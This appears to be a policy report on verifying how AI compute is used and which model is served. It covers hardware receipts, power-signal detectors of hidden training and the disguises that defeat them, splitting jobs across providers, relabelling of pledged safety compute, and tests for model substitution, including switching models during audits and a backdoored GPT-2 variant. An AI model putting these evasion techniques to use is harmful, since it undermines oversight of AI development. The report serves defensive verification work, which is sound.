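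The device stops only the export of results, so the operator can still do hidden work inside the cluster. This makes it very hard to secretly train a model for use elsewhere, because the operator would have to explain exporting a file as large as the weights. The device is much less effective against secret experiments. The useful result of a month's research may be that one training method works better than another, which an engineer can remember and use elsewhere.

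*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a larger system that includes network taps. The taps would capture evidence of every run of a model, and a sealed facility would audit random samples. The draft argues that coarse totals, such as the number of operations or the share of compute used for training, reveal too little about whether a party is following detailed rules. The system's target cost is below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. The draft also notes that a software fault or a cosmic ray can cause a hash mismatch, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on how to investigate one.

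A cruder option is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The chips can still run a model that answers questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth. Training across many groups requires them to exchange updates that can be as large as the model. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and sending them once at 10 megabits a second takes 44 hours. This limit doesn't require access to the operator's code, but newer training methods that exchange less data could make it less effective.

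### Signed receipts from hardware

A chip with secure hardware can sign a receipt for each job that lists the hashes of the code, inputs and outputs. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the receipts with the account of how the compute was used. If the hardware also counts operations, the verifier can add up the counts without learning anything else about the jobs.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious version, called flexHEG. All data and instructions going into or out of the AI chip pass through a second processor, which can read them. Both chips are in a tamper-proof enclosure that wipes the secret signing key if somebody tries to open it. The second processors in a cluster can combine their records into one signed claim, for example that a model's training took fewer than a certain number of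 operations, without revealing the exact figure. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Confidential computing features already on sale can partly check what transferred compute is used for. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that they can prove that the expected model is loaded and that nobody has tampered with the code. It adds that they typically aren't practical for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. They also give limited protection against an attacker with physical access to the chip, and users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

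Zero-knowledge proofs might one day remove the need for that trust. They prove mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveal nothing else about it. Producing one has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, but researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years.

A receipt, whether it comes from hardware or mathematics, shows which program ran, but not what the program does. If the institute names a program "safety evaluation", somebody still has to read the code to find out what it does. A short, harmless-looking job may also take as input weights that took months to train elsewhere, and its receipt would count only the operations in the last step.

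### Classifying workloads from physical signals

Training leaves a physical trace in a chip's energy use. When a model answers a question, the chip does only a forward pass, which turns the input into an output. During training, the chip also does a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it.

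Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's built-in counters are enough to distinguish training from other work. Once a second they recorded nine readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, in 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, without slowing the chips down or accessing any code or data. Its false-positive rate was about 3 per cent. If a verifier used it once on 10,000 chips that were all doing permitted work, it would wrongly flag about 300 of them, so the verifier should investigate further before making an accusation based on a single flag.

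Rahman and Tajdari then tried to fool their own classifier over five rounds. In the last round, the attacker had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy rated training as unlikely. Up to 94 per cent of these attempts succeeded. After the classifier was retrained on related tricks, it caught 43 to 87 per cent of attacks of this kind that it was not trained on. Training spread across several chips was much easier to detect. The classifier caught 99.6 per cent or more of it, because the chips also have to exchange data in recognisable patterns.

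All these results assume accurate counter readings, which an operator who controls the software could falsify. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cables of an H200 chip. From five-second recordings they separated training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that the classifier had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which causes a brief dip in power. They also disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent. A classifier trained on three of the disguises caught the fourth at least 99 per cent of the time, except when the fourth was a method that trains only a small set of added weights and spreads the updates thinly among ordinary answers. The classifier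 caught that method 48 to 88 per cent of the time, or at least 98 per cent with an extra rule for detecting the dip.

When a transfer has a declared purpose, it may be more useful to check whether the chips are doing only what the recipient declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach on an H200. The detector learned only from recordings of declared work, in which the chip read prompts, generated text or sat idle. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

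The weak point is the recording of declared work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed the best-hidden training run and raised no extra false alarms. A detector that raises no alarms may therefore not be working. The verifier has to watch the operator make the recordings, and should occasionally run training that closely resembles the declared work to test the alarm. The recordings should also span several days. With such a reference, the detector wrongly flagged only 0.6 per cent of text generation on a separate test day. In a rougher check, references made from a few minutes on a single day led it to flag an average of 29 per cent of text generation on other days. The experiment used a single chip and a tiny model that did only three things. A testing institute that changes its experiments every week would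 constantly need new recordings.

An alarm in this system indicates undeclared computing, which is not necessarily training. Kimpson's detector was in alarm almost constantly during ordinary non-AI computing, so an institute that forgot to declare a weather simulation would also set it off.

Sensors for a whole data centre would be easier to install than a probe for every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange data, about once a second, and this rhythm shows up in the building's power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring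 still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale trials, training with this disguise also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same quality. However, the power data was simulated, and other machines with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector.

### How much work a power meter can miss

These experiments test whether hidden training is happening. Accounting for compute also requires estimating how much hidden work there could be, and a power meter is much worse for that.

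In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much energy an Nvidia A100 uses per operation. The most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much as the least intensive, mainly because of the number format. Even within one format, energy use varied twofold depending on the numbers being multiplied. An operator can therefore do the declared work with numbers that need less energy, claim to have used numbers that need more, and use the difference for other computation, while the total energy use still matches the claim.

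By running such schedules, they hid work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity while the declared work used about a fifth. They also calculated that a meter could miss work equal to at most 116 per cent of capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the one they used to measure capacity.

| What the verifier knows | Most hidden work it could miss, as a share of capacity |
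|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it, and the chip's clock speed | 34% |
| Also that any hidden work resembles one of two tested AI workloads | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was never cold and idle | 5.9% |

Nobody can yet observe the clock speed reliably from outside, so only the first row is available today. Kimpson and colleagues did not test whether these results for one chip carry over to the example cluster. If they did, 41 per cent would be almost 3 million chip-hours a month, and even 5.9 per cent would be about 425,000, more than the whole unexplained entry. Much of this work could happen during hours the institute had declared as tests, because a busy chip rarely works at full capacity. The verifier should therefore not treat the 5 per cent gap in the records as a limit on how much undeclared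 work the cluster could have done.

### Compute outside the account

An account covers only the declared sites. If the recipient also has 1,000 chips at an undeclared site, those chips provide 720,000 chip-hours a month, twice the unexplained entry, and none of those hours appear in the account. A careful cheat would do the hidden work there and keep the declared cluster's records perfect.

Hidden sites are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and warn that smaller sites may escape notice. Ownership records also have gaps. They cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to named companies. Of the rest, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller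 known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first check to fail as rules cover smaller amounts of compute.

A recipient can also divide a job among several sites, all of them declared. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP and hires 20 providers to do 5 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each part would occupy the example cluster for about two weeks. Every provider could account for all of its compute, but none would have seen a job near the threshold.

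Seferis and Fist distinguish three ways to do this:

- **In sequence.** Each provider continues from the partly trained weights that the previous one produced. This is the simplest and cheapest way, but every job begins by loading a large file of weights and ends by exporting one.
- **In parallel.** Several providers train copies of the model at the same time and regularly exchange updates. Recent experiments needed about 500 times less communication than standard training, but only with small models and a few servers.
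- **In disguise.** The developer makes each job look like something other than training, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that it resembles a public chatbot.

Providers need to compare records to catch the first two. Cloud companies already know which hardware each customer rented, for how long, and how much data went in and out. Seferis and Fist propose that they also verify customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using code numbers instead of names. The verifier could then add up the jobs by customer rather than by data centre. Catching disguised jobs depends on each provider's ability to classify its own workloads, so the evasion results above also matter here.

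They conclude that detection is probably feasible, assuming, among other things, that fewer than ten providers can train a leading model and that providers will share the data. A developer could hire each provider through a different shell company, as chip smugglers do. The records would then have to show who receives the final weights.

Shared records would also help with checking claims that look honest. If two providers each report the same 100,000 chip-hours of safety tests, nobody can see that the hours were counted twice until someone compares the two reports.

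### When a safety test and a capability experiment are the same job

Suppose a safety team tests whether a model can break into computer systems by giving it 2,000 tasks, letting it try each one several times and counting the successes. A product team that wants to sell the model to security companies could run the same tasks on the same model with the same scoring program. The re-run, traffic hashes, receipts and power readings could be identical for both teams.

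Shavit observed in 2023 that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Tests run for different purposes can share even the code and data. They differ in why someone ran them and what they did with the results, and better sensors cannot measure either.

Knowing whether compute was used to train a model or to run one isn't enough to tell safety work from capability work. Safety testers sometimes fine-tune a model to find out whether a criminal could remove its safeguards. A power sensor would correctly classify this as training, even though its purpose is safety. A company can also make its product more capable without any training, by trying out thousands of different instructions.

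The verifier therefore needs evidence from outside the computer. The most useful evidence is a test plan that the recipient commits to in advance, for instance by giving the verifier a hash of it. From the plan, the verifier can calculate how much compute the test needs. For example, 2,000 tasks with ten attempts at each on three versions of the model make 60,000 attempts. At half a chip-hour per attempt, the test needs 30,000 chip-hours. If the account lists 300,000 chip-hours under this test, the recipient has to explain the other 270,000.

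Results also help show whether the compute was used for safety testing. A safety test should lead to a report, and often to a decision, such as adding a safeguard or delaying a release. If the recipient has run tests for a year and cannot name anyone who read the results, its claim to be doing safety testing is doubtful. The report must at least match the logged tests, so that nobody can pass off an old report as the result of a new experiment.

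A verifier can use the recipient's logs to see who ordered each job and where the transcripts went. If the developer added transcripts of the model's successful break-ins to the training data for its next version, the safety test also produced material for capability work. The verifier can check for this by comparing hashes of the transcripts with hashes of the declared training data. A match would be strong evidence, but finding none would prove little, because the developer could change every hash by reformatting the transcripts.

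Staff often know the purpose of a job even when no record shows it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. An engineer may also believe she is working on safety while her manager plans to use the results for something else.

None of this evidence can separate the two purposes when the same work serves both. For example, a test may show that a model loses track of long tasks, which reassures the safety team and tells the product team what to fix. The developer can't unlearn the finding, and a plan written in good faith would look the same whichever team had asked for it. A verifier can't decide whether such work counts as safety testing by measuring more. The rule has to define this in advance through conditions that somebody can check, such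 as that the recipient chose the tests, that the results went to a person outside the developer, and that the transcripts stayed out of the developer's training data.

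## Checking a promised share of compute

A company can move compute between its own departments without a customs form or delivery receipt, so a verifier can rely only on the company's records and its definition of safety work. The best-documented case is OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" but did not state how much compute it had secured.

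The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said that managers routinely refused its requests for chips beyond its quarterly budget. According to one source, nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent a year for four years, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

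The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

In July 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, they asked OpenAI to describe its steps if it would, and to give the actual percentage only if it would not. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company would continue to uphold its promise to give 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the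 US government early access* (2024).

The original text gives Altman's reading some support, because OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but expected many teams to contribute. Kahn's reporting is therefore good evidence that the Superalignment team was short of compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI would not have broken the promise yet if it planned to deliver most of the compute at the end.

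However, the 2023 promise was about superintelligence, and OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. "Safety efforts" is much broader and could include all of that existing work. The change also makes the promise harder to check. An auditor could have looked up how many chip-hours one named team used, but to add up the chip-hours used for safety efforts across a company, someone has to decide which jobs count.

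### Paying companies to move compute away from risky research

A newer proposal would make such shifts a matter of public policy. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support the development of tools for slowing AI progress if that becomes necessary. Experts explain the request by saying that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want a neutral way to verify that all of them are slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

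The Institute for Progress responded with a plan based on a threshold. The government and the companies would work out in advance which kinds of automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems do themselves, are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed the threshold, it would get incentives to move computing power and staff out of that research and into either of two uses:

- spreading the benefits of existing AI, by running models for users and developing new applications, or
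- making further automation safer, through research on the models themselves or on society's defences, for example against cyberattacks.

The Institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to prepare guidelines for such a shift, including how to move the compute and how to keep the companies commercially viable. It does not argue that the risks justify the shift today.

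To check such a shift, a verifier needs to know how the company divides its compute among training, other research and paying customers. The Institute would like companies to publish this breakdown but opposes legally requiring them to. A government could instead require it only from companies that claim the incentive, and keep it confidential.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of their plan, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that no AI verification technology is mature yet. That matters most between rival states. The Institute thinks the threat of legal action may be enough for enforcement within one country. A court can demand a company's records, but the company's promise must be precise enough to check against them.

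### A share of what, and over which period?

Suppose a company pledges safety research "20 per cent of our compute over four years". It uses 100 units of compute in the year it makes the pledge, and its use triples every year, so over four years it uses 4,000 units (100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700). The figures are invented, but the possible readings of the pledge resemble those that Kahn's source described.

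| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units in total, all at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units a year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's use | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The most generous reading of the promise gives researchers 40 times as much compute as the least generous. But a company that intends to give 80 units and one that intends to give 800 would both deliver 20 in the first year, so nobody could tell them apart during that year.

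Growth also lets a company give up a smaller share of its compute by delaying. A company that gives nothing for three years and then hands over 20 units uses only 0.7 per cent of its fourth-year compute to keep its promise. The delay hurts researchers even if they receive the full amount, because they go three years without experiments they could have learned from. A pledge should therefore include annual minimums.

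The phrase "secured to date" could cover only the chips a company is already running, or also chips it has ordered and computing time it has reserved at someone else's data centre. If the company in the example had 100 units running and contracts for another 300, its 20 per cent would be either 20 units or 80. The pledge needs a date and a list of the contracts that count.

### Money, chip-hours or FLOP

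How much compute a dollar pledge provides depends on the price per chip-hour, which the company may set itself. If a company spends $2 an hour to run a chip and charges customers $5, a billion dollars' worth of compute is 500 million chip-hours at cost but only 200 million at the public price. A company that charges its own safety team the public price can report two and a half times what it spent.

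Chip-hours avoid this problem but don't account for differences in chip speed. If the safety team gets 20 per cent of the chip-hours, all on old chips a third as fast as the rest, it has only 7.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity (20 ÷ (20 + 80 × 3)). Counting FLOP would correct for this, but companies rarely need to know the exact number of operations in a small experiment.

A reasonable compromise is to count chip-hours and weight them by each chip's peak speed in a fixed number format. The auditor can do this with an inventory and a table of specifications. This measures the capacity the team had, not how efficiently the team used it, which suits a promise to provide resources.

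The pledge should also specify whether it promises capacity or use. A team may leave some of its chips idle because it can't hire enough engineers, which is no sign of bad faith by the company. But if other teams' work keeps interrupting its jobs, the company hasn't given it the capacity it was promised.

### Relabelling and substitution

A company can meet a precise compute target without doing much more safety work. Suppose it already uses 12 units of compute a year to test its chatbot for harmful answers, and then promises 20 units a year for safety. If the existing tests count toward the promise, the company only has to add 8 units.

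**Relabelling** means counting existing work towards the promise. The company reports its 12 units of chatbot testing as part of the 20 and adds only 8 units of new research. If the pledge said "safety" without defining it, the report is accurate, but it misleads anyone who expected 20 additional units.

**Substitution** means offsetting new safety work by cutting old safety work. The company gives a new research team the full 20 units but reduces chatbot testing from 12 units to 2. The new team's records are accurate, but total safety compute has risen by only 10 units.

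An auditor can expose both relabelling and substitution by comparing total safety compute before and after the pledge, using the same definition for both years. With relabelling, the total rises from 12 units to 20. With substitution, it rises from 12 to 22. Whenever the company changes its definition, it should have to recalculate the earlier year, because otherwise a broader definition will look like growth. It should also have to explain any cut, which may have an innocent cause, such as a new test that finds the same faults with less compute.

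A company could also use outside funding to replace compute it already gives to safety work. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to be able to subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams, which study how to make models do what people intend. If the government pays for 10 units and the company withdraws 10 of its own, the team has no more compute than before, and the subsidy has in effect paid for whatever the company does with the 10 units it withdrew.

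### Choosing a baseline

The comparison needs a baseline, and a company that expects the rule can manipulate it. The company might postpone safety jobs until the baseline year is over, or run extra capability research during that year so that it can cut back later. An average of several years before anyone proposed the rule is harder to manipulate, but it soon goes out of date in a fast-growing industry.

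Rewarding improvement over a baseline can also be unfair to careful companies. If one company raises its safety share from 1 per cent to 5 per cent and another raises it from 15 to 16, the reward goes mostly to the first, which had neglected safety. The Institute wants policies that don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, so an incentive under its plan should depend at least partly on a company's current safety share.

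A share can be the wrong measure for a promise to move compute *away* from something. Suppose a company uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for automated AI research, and a year later uses 120 of its 300 units. The share has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent, but the amount of compute used for this research has doubled. If the danger comes from how fast AI systems improve each other, the promise also needs to limit that amount.

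The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of compute. Under the Institute's proposal, such a system could count either as risky automated research or as the safety work that is supposed to replace it. The guidelines would have to settle this before a company crossed the threshold, because afterwards every company would have a reason to call such a system safety work.

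"Deployment" can mislead in the same way. Automated research uses inference, as answering customers' questions does, so a company could report a large increase in inference as deployment while its automated research grew. The sensors that distinguish training from inference would not reveal this. The verifier should count only inference that outside users requested, and match it against their accounts. Even then, customers may just have bought more, and the company would be claiming credit for ordinary growth.

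### What an auditor can confirm

Large computing clusters use a scheduler, a program that assigns each job to chips and sets when it runs. The scheduler's records usually include who submitted each job and how long it ran. These records, together with bills and contracts, are enough to answer several of the questions above.

| Figure | Main evidence | Does it need a judgement about purpose? |
|---|---|---|
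| Compute secured on the date of the pledge | Purchase and rental contracts, inventories | No, once the pledge defines "secured" |
| Total chip-hours each year, by type of chip | Bills, scheduler records | No |
| Chip-hours used by a named team | Scheduler records | No |
| Requests that managers refused | Budgets, request logs | No |
| Compute used for paying customers | Server logs, customers' bills | Only for free or internal accounts |
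| Compute used for safety across the company | Job descriptions, test plans, results | Yes |
| Increase in safety work since the baseline | The same evidence for both periods | Yes |

With access to these records, an auditor could have checked most of what Kahn's sources alleged about the Superalignment team, including the refused requests. The auditor would still have had to compare the scheduler's total with the bills, in case the company had left out a cluster.

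For figures that require judgement, the auditor can report a range. Suppose that, of the company's 100 units, 6 went to jobs that were clearly safety research and another 9 to jobs with mixed purposes, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably. The auditor can then report that between 6 and 15 per cent of compute went to safety. The company would have kept a promise of 5 per cent and broken a promise of 20 per cent, whichever definition of safety research the auditor used. The definition affects the result only when the promised figure falls within the range.

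### Pledges made in 2026

The largest recent safety pledges are in dollars. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its AI cybersecurity tools, according to The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026). A verifier would need to know whether that figure is the full price of the access, the discount or the cost of providing it. If OpenAI sold access with a list price of $100 for $40 and spent $20 providing it, the same transaction could count as $100, $60 or $20. The pledge gives defenders a product to use, so it is a transfer for deployment and would not count towards a promise of safety research.

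Two weeks later Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each "expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity" for independent evaluation over five years. In its press release, Accenture described the same money as an investment "in AI safety", which could include much more. Accenture also attached a standard legal notice that statements about what it expects are not promises that it will meet a target.

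The two companies' billions may overlap. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, which also bears on the evaluators' independence. If Accenture uses those fees to hire evaluators and counts their salaries as its own investment, both companies can report the same money. A verifier should therefore add up what the evaluators received and spent, not the two announced amounts. The baseline matters here too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies already had a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership, and they could reclassify that group's existing work as part of the new commitment.

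Pledges of compute for science have similar gaps. In October 2026 eleven companies promised $2.4 billion in computing credits and tools to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to research. Nvidia pledged $1 billion of this. According to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*, the White House fact sheet gave no delivery period and did not explain how agencies would share the credits or how the dollar values were calculated.

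Amazon's cloud division was more specific. It offered federal science agencies and their partners up to $50 million in credits over three years and requires them to submit project proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. A verifier can check those proposals against the computing time each project used. But the offer sets no minimum, and because Amazon will apply the credits to existing contracts, an agency could use them to pay for computing it was going to buy anyway.

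## Checking that the model handed over is the one in question

Computing time is useful for a safety test only if the right model runs on it. If a tester has only query access, the provider decides which model produces the reply. The only identification in the reply is a name and perhaps a version number, which the provider also chooses.

In an ordinary sale, a provider might substitute a model to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to do this that customers would struggle to notice, such as compressing the model, skipping some of its layers or cutting the time it spends reasoning. A provider facing a safety test instead wants the test to find few problems, so it may hand over a model that is weaker or more cautious than the one it plans to sell.

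| Difference | Example | How it could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller or compressed model | Weights rounded from 16 bits to 4 | Scores on dangerous tasks come out too low |
| Earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) | A copy from three weeks before training ended | The tests miss abilities that the model gained later |
| Other safeguards | A stricter system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider puts before the user's text | The model refuses requests that it would answer for customers |
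| Change after testing | Further training on programming before release | The test report describes a model that no customer uses |

These differences can be legitimate. Testers often want a version without safeguards because they need to know what the model can do once a criminal has got around the safeguards. But the provider has to declare any difference, and the tester needs a way to check what the provider declares.

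A model's name can guarantee little about how it behaves. *The name is not the model*, a LessWrong post, sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview directly and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. Eleven AI models graded the answers. By their median verdict, the model complied with 57 per cent of the requests through OpenRouter and 12 per cent through Google. In a later comparison of two fixed routes within OpenRouter, both reported the same dated version, but one complied far more often. On a cruder measure, compliance under that dated version fell from 57 to 19 per cent in twelve days.

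The experiment covers one model name and one forwarding service, and it doesn't show that the weights differed or that anyone meant to deceive. The author suspects hidden instructions, but asking the model for an explanation didn't settle whether there were any. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the author's prompt.

### Comparing answers

A verifier who can only query the provider's model can still test whether it behaves like the declared one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The verifier collects answers from the provider and from a reference copy of the declared model, then tests whether both samples could have come from the same model. The verifier needs many answers to each question because a model's answers are partly random.

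One way to compare the samples is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which requires a score for how similar any two answers are:

MMD² = average similarity within the provider's answers + average similarity within the reference answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If one model produced all the answers, answers from different groups are about as similar as answers from the same group, and the result is close to zero. The verifier shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates the result each time to see how far from zero it could get by chance.

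*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2026) describes a test in which the verifier scores a provider's answer to a question, scores a batch of answers from its own authentic copy of the model, and notes where the provider's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly over many questions. Zhu et al. tried the test on compressed, harmfully fine-tuned and completely replaced models, and found that it detected changes better than earlier methods when the number of queries was limited. The queries form no obvious pattern, so a provider has difficulty recognising them and sending them to the genuine model.

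*One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by how often they give each possible one-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word). The verifier compares these frequencies with those from a service it trusts, such as the original developer's own. A check takes at most a few hundred output tokens.

All three methods are well suited to catching a dishonest reseller, because the developer can supply the reference. They are much less useful when the developer is the suspect, because an outside tester has no authentic copy of an unreleased model. The tester can only compare answers the provider gives at different times, which can reveal a change of model but not whether the original was the right one.

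Partial substitution is also hard to detect. Suppose the declared model answers "yes" to a question 50 per cent of the time and the substitute 60 per cent. The verifier knows the 50 per cent figure exactly, accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the substitution.

| Share of answers from the substitute | Resulting "yes" rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
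| All | 60% | About 190 |
| Half | 55% | About 780 |
| One in ten | 51% | About 20,000 |

Dividing the substitute's share by ten multiplies the number of answers the test needs by about a hundred. Better questions can reduce all three numbers, but their ratios stay roughly the same.

*Trust from afar*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that detecting a changed model depended on the choice of questions. It compared GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with fine-tuned, compressed, adaptive and backdoored variants, using the original as the trusted reference. A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the input. The one in the study passed every ordinary kind of question, but a single query designed around the trigger exposed it. That result is a best case, because a real tester usually doesn't know the trigger. A responder that switched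 its behaviour passed when the questions consisted of repeated tokens but failed a single challenge that mixed different kinds of question.

The study also concludes that no statistical test can rule out that a provider switches models for the duration of an audit. This is a serious problem in safety testing, where the tester normally uses an account created by the provider. The provider can send that account to one model and everyone else to another, and taking a larger sample from the account won't reveal the switch. After release, the tester can ask the same questions through ordinary customer accounts that the provider doesn't recognise as the tester's, but no such accounts exist before release.

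### Comparing weights

A recipient who gets the weights can hash them to confirm that they match the file the provider committed to. The recipient can then run them as the reference copy that the statistical tests need. An institute that receives the weights in a secure room before release could later use them to check the public service.

A matching hash does not show whether the provider committed to the right file or serves that file to the public. It also does not cover the system prompt, the filters that block some requests and answers, or the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. In the Gemini experiment, the difference may have come entirely from such components. The author therefore argues that a safety result should refer to the whole served system, not only its weights.

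A hash can also fail to match for harmless reasons. Saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash completely, and so does compressing them to run the model more cheaply. A verifier who treats every mismatch as fraud will accuse honest providers.

Both problems are smaller if the provider commits to a manifest, a list with a separate hash for the weights, the tokenizer, the system prompt, each filter and the settings. The provider publishes one hash of the whole list. If it later changes a filter, comparing the old and new lists shows that the filter changed and the weights did not. Someone could guess a short entry, such as a system prompt, hash the guess and see whether it matches. To prevent this, the provider adds a long random string to each entry before hashing it, and reveals the string only to whoever checks that entry.

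### Running the test in secure hardware

If the provider won't release the weights and the tester won't reveal its questions, they can use confidential computing and run the test in a sealed part of a computer, called an enclave. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that also connects the test to the model's later use:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
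2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new encryption key. The hardware signs a measurement of the loaded software together with the public half of the key. The provider and auditor check both before they send anything.
3. The provider encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the program and questions, in such a way that only this enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the program on the model, isolated from the rest of its software, and produces a single overall result.
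5. The hardware signs a statement that connects the result to the hashes of the model, program and questions. The statement goes into a public log.
6. When the provider deploys the model, another enclave fetches the statement from the log and hashes the weights that the provider loads. If the hashes differ, it refuses to run the model. Otherwise, users receive a signed statement with each answer, linking the model, its test result, the question and the answer.

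Step 3 prevents the provider from training the model on the test questions and the auditor from copying the weights. Step 6 is particularly valuable because most evaluations end with the report.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits. Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors, so for comparison the team also ran the compressed model on the same kind of processor without an enclave and the uncompressed model on a graphics chip.

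| | In the enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

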